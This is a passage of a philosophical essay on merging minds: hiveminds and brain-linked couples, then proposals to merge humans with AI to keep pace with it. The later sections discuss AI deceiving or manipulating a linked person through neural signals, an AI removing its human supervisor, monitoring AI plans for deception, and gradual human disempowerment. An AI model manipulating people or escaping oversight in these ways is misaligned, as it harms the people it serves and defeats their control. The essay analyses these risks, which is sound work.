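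Gunkel's main argument, which is conceptual and follows Haraway, is that the boundaries between humans, animals and machines have already broken down. His clearest example is the Human Genome Project, which treated DNA both as something humans share with all other life and as a kind of program.

Haraway had come to regret that her essay seemed to count Malaysian factory workers among its cyborgs without much thought for their situation. Gunkel accordingly limits the "we" in his claim to people whom Western humanism has always treated as fully human. He thinks announcing the end of the human to people who never had that status would be a kind of neocolonial violence.

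Gunkel returned to the subject in *Resistance is futile* (2015), where he argued that becoming cyborgs need not be a threat. In a reply published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Danaher says that Gunkel is wrong to target humanism. In his view the Borg are frightening because they undermine individualism, the view that separate selves are the source of value and the bearers of rights. Danaher gives the example of Leslie Baugh, who lost both arms in an industrial accident and received robotic ones that connect to his nervous system. Baugh is plainly both a cyborg and an individual with rights of his own.

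Danaher is right about this. A pacemaker does not connect its owner to anyone else, so Gunkel's evidence shows that many people are part machine, but not that anyone has begun to merge into a collective.

### Two kinds of unity

Danaher and Petersen distinguish a broad sense of "hivemind" from a narrow one. In the broad sense, the members together form an additional agent but remain agents themselves. A close couple or a good team may already be a hivemind of this kind. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective. They have no moral value of their own, and nobody could recover them as separate agents. Danaher and Petersen think there is no sharp line between the two, but they mostly defend the narrow kind because it is harder to accept.

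They also distinguish two ways minds can come together. A group has rational unity to the extent that its members share beliefs, desires, intentions and ways of deciding, as if they were a single agent. It has phenomenological unity to the extent that its members share experiences, such as seeing the same colour or feeling the same pain. Both kinds of unity increase the more people share and the longer they share it.

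The two can come apart. Here are rough placements for some real groups and some imaginary ones:

| Group | Rational unity | Phenomenological unity |
|---|---|---|
| A large country | Low, because citizens disagree about so much | Very low |
| A company whose staff plan everything together | Fairly high during working hours | Very low |
| A couple raising a child | Fairly high, despite some arguments | Low |
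| A grandmother who sees a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes | Low | High for sight, but brief |
| Two enemies whose implants make them feel each other's pain | Very low | High for pain only |
| Bernal's compound mind | High | High |
| The Borg | Almost complete | High |

The company's staff can pursue a common plan without sharing any feelings, and their thoughts remain private. The two enemies have lost some privacy but can still disagree about everything. Only groups with a great deal of both kinds of unity come close to the Borg. High rational unity threatens dissent and high phenomenological unity threatens privacy, so a society could reasonably accept one risk and refuse the other.

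Rational unity already exists in small groups. Danaher and Petersen note that partners can act as one agent for years, despite occasional conflict, since a single person also has conflicting desires. They think it is implausible to call most countries single agents. Phenomenological unity is much more speculative, because many philosophers think experiences are necessarily private. Danaher and Petersen counter with the philosopher Paul Churchland, who noted that the two halves of a brain already exchange information through a thick bundle of nerve fibres and suggested that the brains of different people could learn to do the same. Another proposal is an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that would connect smoothly to two brains at once.

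### An argument for keeping an open mind

Danaher and Petersen's opening argument is meant only to make readers willing to consider a hivemind. They argue that moral opinion has changed dramatically over time and differs between cultures, so people should accept that some of their present values may be wrong and be open to others. One of those present values is individualism, which is fairly recent. Historians have traced its slow growth in Europe, and the early Greeks put the family and the state first. Many Buddhists deny that there is a self.

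This argument supports a good deal of humility but gives little reason to doubt individualism in particular. Danaher and Petersen's main examples of moral change are the rejection of slavery, of legal torture and of the denial of equal rights to women. In each case people came to take more individuals seriously. One might conclude from that history that societies usually go wrong by caring too little about individuals.

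Danaher and Petersen also argue that a hivemind is less alien than it sounds, because people could approach it gradually. They imagine a small button on the skull that lets a woman at a party silently tell her husband that she needs to leave. Later versions send pictures and sounds, then touch, and finally emotions. People already share photographs and thoughts eagerly online, so it is hard to believe they would refuse such devices. They could justify each step by values they already hold, even if the last one led to a radically different way of life.

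The prediction is plausible, but Gandhi's pills show why it is not a justification. He also had a good reason to take each one. If sharing emotions made people less attached to their privacy, they would judge the next device by standards that the last one had changed.

### The four goods of a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen argue only that a hivemind could provide enough of what people already value to make up for significant losses. They do not claim that it would be the best future or that joining one would involve no sacrifice. Similarly, a devoted parent may give up some success at work, but nobody concludes from this that parenthood is undesirable.

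Danaher and Petersen's most appealing example is **intimacy**. Friends and lovers try to understand each other, but the anthropologist Ernest Becker complained that even in sex, people mostly encounter each other's exteriors. Sharing experiences would remove that barrier. One objection is that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a broad hivemind would still be somewhat separate, and that the concept of intimacy doesn't rule out complete union.

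The reply works for the broad kind but is much less convincing for the narrow kind, because intimacy seems to be a relation between people, and lovers enjoy being chosen by somebody else. If two lovers became a single mind, that mind might be happy, but it would have nobody to be close to unless it met someone new.

**Achievement** concerns solving problems and reaching worthwhile goals. Danaher and Petersen say that an untrained chimpanzee would always outlive an untrained human in the wild. Humans do well only because they inherit tools and knowledge from a group. Science now depends on large teams, and some papers contain more than any one author understands. Studies also suggest that the same research effort now produces less. Danaher and Petersen conclude that people will need more rational unity to keep making progress. They add that curing cancer matters far more than which individual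 does it.

These are good arguments for better cooperation, but they give little reason for people to give up their individuality, since the large teams that Danaher and Petersen describe made their discoveries without doing so. Separate minds also have an advantage in research, because a colleague who does not share your assumptions may notice that they are false.

**Impartiality** is the good most directly relevant to human values. Danaher and Petersen argue that people favour themselves partly because they think of themselves as separate. Parfit said he felt freer when he stopped believing in a deep fact about his identity, and some Buddhists blame attachment to the self for greed, pride and jealousy. If everyone belonged to one mind, nobody could put their own interests before anyone else's. Danaher and Petersen acknowledge that individualism also encourages responsibility, courage and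 charity, and that people who keep it can live good lives.

However, in *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) doubt that a collective mind would be impartial. A hivemind of a thousand people might look after its members well but care nothing for the family next door. Perfect impartiality would require everyone to join, which is the feature of the Borg that people fear most. Even then, it would be an odd kind of altruism, because the hivemind would be helping parts of itself, like a woman rubbing her own sore foot.

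The remaining good is **meaning**. Some philosophers think a meaningful life consists of satisfying experiences, some think it consists of doing valuable things such as finding truth or creating beauty, and others think it requires both. Following the philosopher Baptiste Le Bihan, Danaher and Petersen argue that none of these theories requires the experiences or deeds to belong to a single human being. Robert Nozick thought people found meaning by going beyond their limits and connecting with something larger, and joining a hivemind would literally do this. A hivemind might also give its members a longer life, much as a company can outlive its founders.

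The comparison with companies offers little comfort, because a company's survival does not keep its founders alive. A hivemind would do more for its members only if their memories and concerns continued inside it, and if Parfit was right that such psychological connections are what matter in survival.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm debated mind-merging with Danaher in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* in 2021. Nyholm mostly set aside technological doubts and concentrated on conceptual and evaluative ones. He drew on Ronald Dworkin's book *Justice for Hedgehogs*, which presents values as a network whose parts support and help to define one another. This is a problem for any list of goods that a hivemind could provide, because if Dworkin is right, people cannot remove individualism and expect friendship, achievement and generosity to stay the same. A hivemind might have something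 called intimacy, but its defenders would need a new argument that it was worth having.

### Whether people could stop being separate agents

Other critics think that people cannot simply abandon individualism. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), accepts for the sake of argument that Parfit was right about the metaphysics of identity, but argues that people still have a practical reason to regard themselves as single agents. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, your body would try to do two things at once and accomplish neither. The halves have to settle their differences because they have only one body to act with.

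Korsgaard adds that when people deliberate, they choose between their desires for reasons instead of just waiting to see which is strongest. In doing so, they take up the standpoint of one agent. This unity also has to last, because careers, friendships and families take years. She reverses the usual explanation when she writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

She accepts that there are agents of other sizes. People who share a territory become a state when they adopt a way of making decisions together, which requires no mysterious extra entity. She also accepts that with different technology, the human body might not be the basic unit of action. Danaher and Petersen use this point because their argument is about such technology.

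But Korsgaard's argument is more useful for predicting which links would merge people into one agent than this reply suggests. The halves of a brain must agree because they share a body. Two people with linked brains would still have two bodies, so one could go to work while the other stayed in bed. They could share every sensation and still have no practical need to become one agent. They would need to if they shared control of their bodies, or if they had to work together so constantly that they could not act alone. A cautious designer could therefore let people share feelings while leaving each person in control of their own body.

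Tim Christie, whose 2009 paper Danaher and Petersen discuss, bases a similar objection on biology. He thinks human morality reflects the fact that each human is a separate organism, rather than part of a superorganism as bees and ants are. He concludes that a society like the Borg, whose members share experiences, would have a morality so different from ours that we can hardly imagine it.

Danaher and Petersen reply that humans are more like bees than Christie allows, since they build cultures that no individual planned or fully understands. They also mention the philosopher Galen Strawson, who says he experiences himself as a series of short-lived selves rather than as one person with a continuing story. This is a good counterexample to the claim that everyone needs a strong sense of a lasting self, but it does not count against people being separate at any given moment, since no one else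 feels Strawson's hunger.

Christie's thought experiment doesn't show that the collective's morality would be bad. If people can barely imagine that morality, they can't justifiably condemn it, but they also have no good reason to praise it. Danaher and Petersen need such a reason because they are recommending the change.

Danaher and Petersen also reply that a hivemind could itself be a larger individual, and that it could have the freedom and responsibility people now value in themselves. But transferring a value to a larger agent is different from preserving it for the people who had it before. For example, a country can be independent while its citizens are not free.

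### The record of collectivist regimes

Many people will think the hivemind has already been tried, because communist and nationalist regimes put the group before the individual and millions of people suffered or died. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes were not trying to create a group mind. Communists wanted to end capitalism and bring about equality and freedom, and nationalists wanted an ethnically pure state. Their leaders accepted terrible sacrifices because they believed utopia would follow. The regimes also used force and lacked any technology that could really unite people.

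The victims suffered as individuals because they were still individuals, despite the official ideology of unity. A complete narrow hivemind would have no separate victims to oppress.

On the way there, however, people would be partly joined and still able to suffer alone. Somebody would have to decide how closely to link them, and could describe any objector as a fault in the connection. This resembles the situation in which collectivist regimes did the most harm. Danaher and Petersen's case therefore depends on their insistence on consent, which would have to hold at every intermediate stage.

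### Consent and the way out

It is unclear whether anyone could consent to joining a narrow hivemind. One objection is that consent only makes sense between individuals, so a supporter of the hivemind has no reason to ask for it. Danaher and Petersen reply that most people still live in an individualist society and should follow its rules while they are leaving it. Consent would therefore matter until everyone had merged, though it might lose its importance after that.

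Another objection is that joining a hivemind is like selling oneself into slavery, which most people think nobody can validly agree to. Danaher and Petersen find the comparison misleading. A slave is still a separate person who wants to be free, which is part of what makes slavery so terrible. Members who kept their individuality in a hivemind should be free to withdraw. Those who dissolved completely would be more like people who choose euthanasia, except that some parts of their minds would continue. Anyone who thinks a person can rationally choose to die should accept that a person could rationally choose to dissolve into a hivemind. Danaher and Petersen still recommend trying a moderate link before doing anything irreversible.

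The comparison with euthanasia is honest, but it makes joining a hivemind much less attractive. People who ask for euthanasia usually want to escape suffering, whereas a healthy person who dissolved into a hivemind would give up a good life for one that nobody could describe to them. The advice to try a moderate link also has limits, because a week of shared sights and sounds might reveal little about what it is like to have no self.

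Nobody can leave a narrow hivemind, because by definition its individual members can no longer be recovered. In a broad one, the main question is whether a member could still form the wish to leave and act on it.

### Couples who share a mind

In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) examine this problem on the smallest scale, with two consenting adults. They describe a spectrum that starts with "connected companions", an ordinary modern couple who text and call each other. Further along, Sarah and her partner wear electrode headbands that recognise a few thoughts, such as "I love you", and play them to the other person in a copy of the thinker's voice. Implants under the skin let Sarah feel warmth in her palm when he imagines holding her hand. A "harmonized pair" can exchange some thoughts and emotions directly but remain two people. The spectrum ends with the "singular duo",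 whose memories, character and preferences have combined into one new mind.

According to Zohny and Savulescu, where a couple belongs on this spectrum depends on how long the link lasts, how much control each partner keeps, how far each needs the other's brain to think or remember, and whether they see themselves as one or two. Speed also matters, because a sudden merger could replace both partners' psychological identities with a new one, while a gradual merger might preserve them.

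The danger that most resembles the Borg is being "locked out", where one partner comes to control what the pair says and does while the other remains conscious but powerless. Domination can also be much subtler. In one example, whenever Sarah begins to doubt the relationship, her partner secretly uses electrical stimulation to make her feel more attached and less willing to take risks. She thinks her feelings have changed naturally, and to outsiders the couple would seem to have got over a bad patch.

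Zohny and Savulescu note that such abuse might sometimes be easier to prove than ordinary coercive control, which often leaves no record. The law could require manufacturers to show users what a device has done and to warn them about unauthorised stimulation. This would help Sarah only if her partner could not alter the record, so someone outside the relationship should probably keep it.

If one partner wants a "divorce" and the other does not, Zohny and Savulescu see no reason why anyone should have to keep sharing their experiences, although the interests of both would count. The harder case is a partner who no longer wants to leave because the merger has changed them. Before merging, people could write an advance directive asking to be disconnected if their core values change. But the merged person might reject the directive, and Zohny and Savulescu admit it is unclear whose wishes should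 then be followed.

They also imagine a singular duo that separates into the original two people for a few hours each week. The merged mind wants to take antidepressants, but one or both of the originals refuse. Zohny and Savulescu treat this as a conflict between three agents whose interests somebody has to weigh. The case also suggests a safeguard of requiring couples to disconnect regularly, so that each partner could say alone whether they wanted to go back. Their answers would be imperfect evidence, since a link might have lasting effects, but better evidence than the merged mind's assurance that everyone was happy. The safeguard would not help a couple who could no longer separate.

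### Who is responsible for what a linked mind does

On the ordinary view, people who act together know that they are doing so. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that two people jointly intend to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, their plans fit, and all this is common knowledge between them. Lyreskog and colleagues argue that linked brains could act together without meeting these conditions. In one experiment, monkeys solved a task through a brain link without knowing that the others existed. People in a network might likewise feel that they were simply thinking, even if the decision came from all of them.

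When people with linked brains act, it could be unclear whose intention it was. Suppose Ana and Ben link their brains, and during the link the pair decides to empty a relative's bank account. Afterwards each remembers wanting to do it, but neither can tell whether the desire began in their own brain or the other's. They might be guilty jointly or as individuals, or the guilty party might be the linked mind, which no longer exists.

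Lyreskog and colleagues tentatively suggest first asking whether the link is reversible. If nobody can separate the members, we may have to treat them as one large individual. If they can separate, each could be responsible for the group actions they intended or could have foreseen. Ana would be responsible if she knew that linking with Ben tended to make them both reckless, even if the idea of theft was his, but not if she could not have foreseen anything like that. This seems fair, and it resembles how people judge someone who gets drunk knowing that drink makes them violent.

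The rule is harder to apply to large networks. Lyreskog and colleagues describe systems in which software combines contributions from thousands of people, each working on a small part of a problem. Perhaps no member would understand why the group reached its decision, and the software might be too complicated for anyone to explain. A few members might also see all the information while the rest saw only fragments. If people are responsible only for what they could foresee, there might be no one responsible for a harmful decision.

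That would give anyone who wanted to avoid blame a reason to build a network that nobody understood. Laws could discourage this by holding whoever designed or ran the network responsible for its decisions, and by holding members who saw everything to a higher standard than those who saw only fragments.

Lyreskog and colleagues conclude that philosophers need new concepts that do not classify every action as either individual or collective. Zohny and Savulescu, who also worked on *Merging Minds*, are more conservative about medical care. They think existing ideas of consent and patients' interests are adequate as long as doctors can identify whose interests are at stake. Doctors would treat a harmonized pair as two patients who may disagree and a singular duo as one patient with two bodies, though they may still have to decide which body should receive a medicine.

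## Arguments about competition with AI

The best-known supporters of merging humans with machines want it because they expect AI to overtake unaided humans, and this worries them. They think people will keep some influence over the future only by joining with AI.

### Why Altman and Musk think people should merge

Altman made this case in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*, which The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* quotes. He thought somebody was bound to build AI more capable than humans unless people destroyed themselves first. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so everyone should want "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. Otherwise humans might turn out to be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer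 and then hands control to a larger one. Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and said most guesses in Silicon Valley put it between 2025 and 2075.

People fight each other despite belonging to one species, though, and merging would probably not produce a single team. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects many people to go on living much as they do now while some "plug in". That would leave merged people, unmerged people and AI systems with no human part, and any of these groups could come into conflict. Altman wants the team's members to care about each other, but if engineers could build AI that cared about people, it could live peacefully beside them without merging.

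Elon Musk launched Neuralink in 2016 to get ahead of superhuman intelligence, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). He thinks the main obstacle is how slowly brains and computers exchange information. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that speakers have to compress a complicated idea into a few syllables and hope that listeners can expand them into roughly the same idea. He puts the average person's output at less than one bit per second, because nobody produces 86,400 "tokens" of communication in the 86,400 seconds of a day. An AI might communicate at terabits per second. Musk says that talking to people would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI, so even a benign one would get bored waiting for them to finish.

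Musk's arithmetic treats a token as one bit, but a word usually carries several. Someone who spoke 16,000 words a day, at ten bits each, would average nearly two bits per second, which is still tiny beside a terabit. More seriously, Musk averages over 24 hours, including sleep and silence, so his figure partly measures how much people want to say. He also concedes that compressing an idea may help people work out what matters in it, and he expects people with faster links to become more verbose.

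Verdict quotes Musk as saying that even if AI is benign "we will be left behind", but that a fast enough interface would let people "go along for the ride". He does not claim that merged humans would be as clever as the machines. He told Fridman that people would contribute will. In his account, the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion, produces desires for food and sex, and the far more intelligent cortex spends much of its effort satisfying them. Phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and Musk hopes that AI will do the same. In another interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says he wants to spread machine intelligence widely so that governments and large corporations do not have a monopoly on it.

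Some supporters would avoid surgery. *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with the flood of inventions that AI will cause, but predicts that most of this augmentation will come from headbands, earphones and other wearable devices. It compares the change to the invention of writing, which made longer chains of reasoning possible by letting people look at their own thoughts.

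### Whether implants would add much

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubts that implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. Surgery carries risks of infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, which a paralysed patient may accept but a healthy person probably would not. Most of the benefits are also available without surgery. The retina already takes in nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. *SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, summarises his further point that brains probably have other bottlenecks.

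The retina already carries information into the brain quickly, but Musk complains mostly about getting information out, and he has a point, because people have no comparable channel for output. How much faster output would help depends on what the person is doing. A novelist who types 50 words a minute and finishes 1,000 words in a day has spent 20 minutes typing. A perfect implant would save her those 20 minutes but wouldn't shorten the time she spends deciding what to write. It would help far more for a man with paralysis who has a sentence ready and needs several minutes to spell it out.

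Bostrom adds that extra data would not make anyone think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that process it, which make up nearly the whole brain. He argues that anyone who could build replacements for all those parts could build a human-level AI, which would run just as well outside a skull.

Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* replies that tiny robots in the bloodstream might one day connect brains to enormous computing power, with the brain supplying the values and goals. This accepts Bostrom's view that the machines would do most of the thinking. The case for merging then depends on whether a slow brain could direct a fast machine.

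### The brain as the slow part of a hybrid

When only part of a process gets faster, the rest limits how much faster the whole can get. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Suppose a job would take a person 1,000 hours, and a machine can do 90 per cent of it 1,000 times faster. The machine finishes its share in 54 minutes, but the person still needs 100 hours for the rest, so the pair is only about ten times faster than the person alone. If the person has to do just 1 per cent, the job takes about 11 hours and the pair is about 91 times faster.

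An implant might speed up the person's part as well. If the person must do a share *h* of the work and the implant makes them *k* times faster, while the machine does everything else *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h*/*k* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With a machine that is 1,000 times faster than a person, the results are as follows.

| Share of the work the person must do | No implant | Implant doubles the person's speed | Implant makes the person ten times faster |
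|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 times faster | 20 times | 92 times |
| 1 per cent | 91 times | 167 times | 503 times |
| 0.1 per cent | 500 times | 667 times | 910 times |
| None | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

A company would gain most by removing people from the work altogether. Even by cutting the human share of the work from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, it could gain as much as by making its staff think ten times faster, and without surgery.

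niplav (2021), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, describes how the bottleneck would move. While AI is worse than people at most tasks, the AI holds the pair back. Once it is better, the person does, partly because the machine has to translate increasingly alien ideas into human concepts. Systems with no human part could then outcompete the hybrids. The Conversation published a similar reply to Musk in 2017, which accepts that people may at first fill gaps in what machines can do, such as judgements that depend on context, but expects those gaps to close.

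Even some enthusiasts agree. A reader's comment on niplav's essay quotes a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which reports that Kurzweil expected brain-computer links to let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades. In the same survey, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis says the biological part of a hybrid would become so insignificant that the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure machine.

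Machines might still need people's tacit knowledge, meaning the things people know how to do but cannot write down. *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that a close link with humans could give AI access to this knowledge. A nurse, for example, may sense that a patient is about to get worse before she can say why. But an AI that learned to do the same from her brain would no longer need it, so people's advantage might not last.

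The calculation also assumes that the machine has to wait for the person, which is often false. Someone who only sets the goals takes up very little time, as Reason's proposal requires. But if a woman asked an AI to run her charity and checked on it once a year, an AI that worked 1,000 times faster than she does could do about 1,000 years of her work between checks. It would have to settle many questions about what she meant by helping people. The hybrid would be faster if she decided less, but she would have less control over what it did. Speed also matters more in some areas than in others. A court may prefer a careful verdict next month to an instant one today, and voters could insist on human judges even if machines were quicker.

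### Linking a brain to an AI with bad aims

Strad, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, hopes that merging would make AI safer, because the motives of an AI that was part of us might be tied to ours more firmly than any programmer could tie them. In a 2017 essay on Neuralink, the journalist Tim Urban concluded that the AI would feel like part of oneself. When it solved a problem, you would think "I got it", just as you say "I'm hungry" and not "my limbic system is hungry".

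A person merged with an AI could feel like a single agent even if the AI's aims were quite different from their own. In Zohny and Savulescu's example, Sarah's partner secretly stimulates her brain, and she believes that her renewed affection is her own. An AI with harmful aims could likewise send a person ideas that felt like their own. niplav points out that people have had a long time to evolve defences against manipulation through speech, but no time to evolve them against signals sent straight to their neurons. An interface that could only read from the brain would avoid this danger, though the AI could still learn a good deal from it about how to persuade the person.

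Musk's comparison with the limbic system doesn't remove the problem either. The cortex and the limbic system evolved in the same body, and neither could survive or reproduce without the other. An AI might not depend in this way on the person it was linked to. According to niplav, an AI with different aims would have a reason to remove that person from the system, because the person could interfere with its plans.

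niplav considers most proposals for merging to be proposals for faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already correct an AI, read its plans and switch it off, and an implant would let them do these things sooner. If it doubled their effectiveness as a supervisor, they would lose the advantage as soon as the AI became twice as capable. Implants would also help the people who build more powerful AI as much as those who try to make it safe.

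In one better-developed idea, an AI would show outcomes to people with implants, measure how much they liked them, and learn to aim for the outcomes they liked most. In another, a supervisor would follow an AI's thinking in real time and notice if it began to plan a deception. These could be useful, although niplav doubts that the brain stores its ultimate aims separately from its habits and plans, in a form that an AI could read. After working through the arguments, niplav valued research on brain interfaces for this purpose about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still thought other kinds of safety research were more promising.

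The philosopher Carl Shulman, whom the same reader quotes, is more dismissive. He says that making AI safe by linking people to it basically requires a safe AI to link them to, which makes the link superfluous. This seems right for a link to a complete AI with its own aims, but it does not apply to an implant that only improves someone's memory, because a memory aid has no aims to correct.

### Whether implants could arrive in time

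Merging can't help people keep up with AI if AI surpasses them decades before merging is possible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

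Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by then had been under 4 per cent even in Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions, from widespread scepticism to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's new expectation of superintelligence by 2030.

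Implants have moved much more slowly. In July 2019 Musk hoped to put them in people the following year, but Neuralink's first patient did not receive one until January 2024. Later that year Musk told Fridman that implants might carry a megabit per second in about five years, or around 2029. He also said it would make sense to consider augmenting healthy people once thousands of patients had used the devices for years at minimal risk. Even if Musk's forecast proves right, AI would surpass healthy people before they got their first implants, based on Lifland and colleagues' dates and probably on Patel's too. Altman's own venture, Merge Labs, is at an earlier stage. When OpenAI invested in January 2026, its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) described the company as a research lab with a long-term mission.

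One reply is that AI will speed up work on implants. Altman imagines a major breakthrough in materials one year leading to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" the next. AI could help to design better electrodes, but doctors would still need years to find out whether a device stays safe in somebody's head. More importantly, people would be merging after the AI had become extremely capable. They would already have depended on its good behaviour, so the merger could not be what protected them.

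The timing objection is weaker if governments slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which could give researchers time to develop implants, though it would also reduce the need to hurry. The objection does not apply to the mildest form of merging, relying on a chatbot, which anyone can do today, but this leaves people's brains as slow as before.

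### Emulation and biological uplift as alternatives

Some people who doubt that implants would be enough want to raise human intelligence in other ways. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Biological superintelligence*, recommends building minds that work like human brains before anyone builds a very different kind of AI. These minds could be uploads, people with implants, organic brains enlarged by genetic engineering, or software that copies the brain's general organisation. The post claims that this would avoid the problem of giving AI good aims, because such minds would be human or close to it.

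Uploads, unlike implants, would avoid the limit described by Amdahl's law. A computer that ran an upload at 1,000 times the speed of a brain would speed up the human share of the work along with everything else, so that share would no longer limit the overall speed. niplav suggests that fast uploads could spend many subjective years working out how to make AI safe while little time passed outside.

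It is much less clear that every mind on the post's list would share human values. niplav places them on a spectrum from ordinary people to people with implants, then uploads, and finally AI that only imitates people, and expects those further along to be less trustworthy, especially in unfamiliar situations. Software with the brain's general organisation might learn and plan as people do but lack their affection for children. Even faithful uploads might be dangerous, since power has corrupted many ordinary humans.

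Biological uplift would keep people closer to what they are now than merging with machines would. Bostrom discusses "iterated embryo selection", in which scientists would run many rounds of genetic selection in a laboratory within a single human generation. He thinks genetic methods might eventually produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Children born this way would love their parents and need their friends as other children do, which should appeal to people with a human-centred outlook. But a child born in 2028 would not finish school until the 2040s. A commenter on *Biological superintelligence* objects to altering embryos because of this delay, and expects human-level AI to arrive before uploading and good brain extensions too.

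All these routes therefore depend on a long delay in AI development. If people could arrange that delay, biological uplift would have a clear advantage over uploading for anyone unsure whether a person survives an upload.

### Pressure to enhance in order to compete

Even if merging failed to keep humanity level with AI, it might still help one person get ahead of another. Suppose two lawyers compete for the same clients, and an implant would let either read a contract in a minute. If only one gets it, she wins the clients. If both get it, they divide the clients as before, but both have had brain surgery. Each is better off with the implant whatever the other does, so both may choose it even if they would prefer that neither had one.

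The race benefits clients, who get faster work, but the burden falls on people who did not want the implant. *Humanity's Next Leap* calls merging a matter of personal liberty and opposes early regulation, yet it expresses hope that people will be able to opt out and doubt that market forces alone would let them. This is a difficulty for its position, because a lawyer who is legally free to refuse the implant but would lose her practice does not have the say that unenhanced people need.

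Countries could end up in the same race. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes a study's conclusion that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If one army gave its officers implants, its rivals might have to do the same, and no single country's laws could stop that race.

Agreements can stop some races to gain an advantage. Sports federations ban drugs that would improve everyone's performance, because athletes would rather compete without them. To the extent that the ban works, it works because officials can test for the drugs and exclude anyone who refuses to be tested. Regulators could probably detect an implant in a courtroom, but would find it much harder to tell whether a lawyer had relied on a chatbot the night before.

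### How selection could remove what people value

Even if merging succeeded and the merged people kept all their values, competition could still reduce the influence of those values by rewarding the people, companies or copies that cared about them least. Unlike Gandhi's pills, which changed what one man wanted, this kind of selection can work without changing anybody's mind, because it changes who does well and who exists.

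In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), the British scholar Alexander Thomas argues that this pressure comes from existing capitalism. Companies develop technology for profit, so enhancement would tend to fit people to the needs of the economy and lower the standing of those the economy did not need. An employer might pay for an implant that kept a worker alert through a 14-hour shift, but would have little reason to pay for one that made her a better friend. Thomas's argument requires less technology than any other in this group. It assumes that markets largely decide which enhancements people get, that workers have little bargaining power, and that governments do not step in. The first two assumptions are realistic in many places, but public health services pay for many treatments that no employer would. People also buy things for pleasure, and many might choose an implant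 that made music sound better.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that would exist even if no one merged with machines. They think economies and states serve human interests fairly well because both depend on people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of national income in the United States, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will obey. If AI did all of this work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose to those that did not, and states would have less reason to keep their citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to countries funded by oil, whose rulers depend less on their people. Each change would make the next harder to resist, since companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture.

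People might become richer for a time while losing influence, and later find that they could not compete with machines for land and energy. Merging might prevent this if an economy of merged workers still needed people, which would depend on how much of the work the human part of each worker did. If the human part slowed the machine part down, employers would have the same reason to remove it as they had to replace ordinary staff.

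The argument assumes that AI can replace people at nearly everything, that institutions follow competitive incentives, and that people fail to agree on limits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says such scenarios also assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. Mass unemployment might instead lead to strikes or new governments that halt the process. Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is certain, and suggest taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that countries that limit AI could fall behind those that do not.

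In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers a world in which uploading works. Most of the uploads, which he calls "ems", run far faster than a brain. Companies can copy a good worker for roughly the cost of the hardware, so wages fall to what it costs to keep an em running. Most ems are copies of a small number of extremely productive people, and many last only long enough to finish a task. Ordinary humans are too slow to compete for jobs and have to live on what they own.

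Human values would partly survive in this world. Hanson assumes that engineers can copy brains without understanding them well enough to redesign them, so ems still fall in love, gossip and make friends. But most of the variety of human life disappears, along with much of its leisure. He also assumes that emulation arrives before other AI can do the same work, which now looks unlikely, and that no government limits copying. A minimum wage for ems, or a rule that anyone who makes a copy must provide for it, would change the result a good deal.

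Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns readers not to judge whether ems would be miserable by imagining themselves in an em's place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but an employer could copy someone who loved the job and wanted nothing else. A supporter of the enhancement-centred outlook might accept a world of such workers if their experiences were good enough. Someone with a human-centred outlook could agree that the workers were happy and still regret the loss of family life.

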